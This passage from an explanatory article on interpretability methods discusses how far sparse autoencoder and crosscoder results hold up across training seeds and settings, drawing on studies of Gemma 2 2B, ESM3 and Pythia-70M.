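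On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but most were artifacts of these two kinds. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the latents that seemed chat-specific were genuine, including latents for false information and several kinds of refusal.

The two crosscoders nevertheless captured the same amount of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues put the base model's activations into the chat model, which distorted its predictions, and then added the contributions of all the crosscoder's latents. With either crosscoder, this removed 59% of the distortion over whole responses and 78% over the first few tokens. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the candidate latents that looked most specific to chat removed 50% of the distortion over the first few tokens, while the other half removed 6%. The same ranking did not identify the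 important latents in the L1 crosscoder.

### Particular latents and totals

Totals over many latents should be more stable than results about particular ones, because any two accurate SAEs reconstruct nearly the same activation. In the earlier example of basis ambiguity, SAE A and SAE B rebuilt the same activation from different latents. Removing all the latents subtracts the same vector with either SAE. Removing only the first latent subtracts (1, 0) with one SAE and (−1, 0) with the other, so the same experiment would push the network in opposite directions.

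The share of latents with a given property can be stable across seeds even when many of the latents don't match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared 32,768-latent SAEs trained with two different seeds and found that only 54.5% of latents matched. But the share of latents that also appeared in every larger dictionary was 48.5% for one seed and 48.8% for the other.

Individual latents can survive retraining if the dictionary is small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 latents to sort the steps of a model's reasoning into categories. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the latents matched on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886. The categories therefore don't depend much on the seed, although they may still depend on the choice of 15 latents.

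A total can also be wrong even if it is stable across seeds. Retraining the uncentered SAE on ESM3 with new seeds would probably have given a similarly low count of protein concepts, because the same offset in the activations would have killed latents in every run. Centering raised the count. Researchers therefore need to vary the settings as well as the seed.

Few published studies do either, and those that retrain their SAEs often repeat only part of the analysis. One obstacle is that developers usually release SAEs from a single training run. Li had to train new SAEs for the attribution-graph study because no public release offered a second seed. Training them took about 21 hours on one GPU, which is manageable for a model as small as Pythia-70M, but SAEs with millions of latents would need far more compute.
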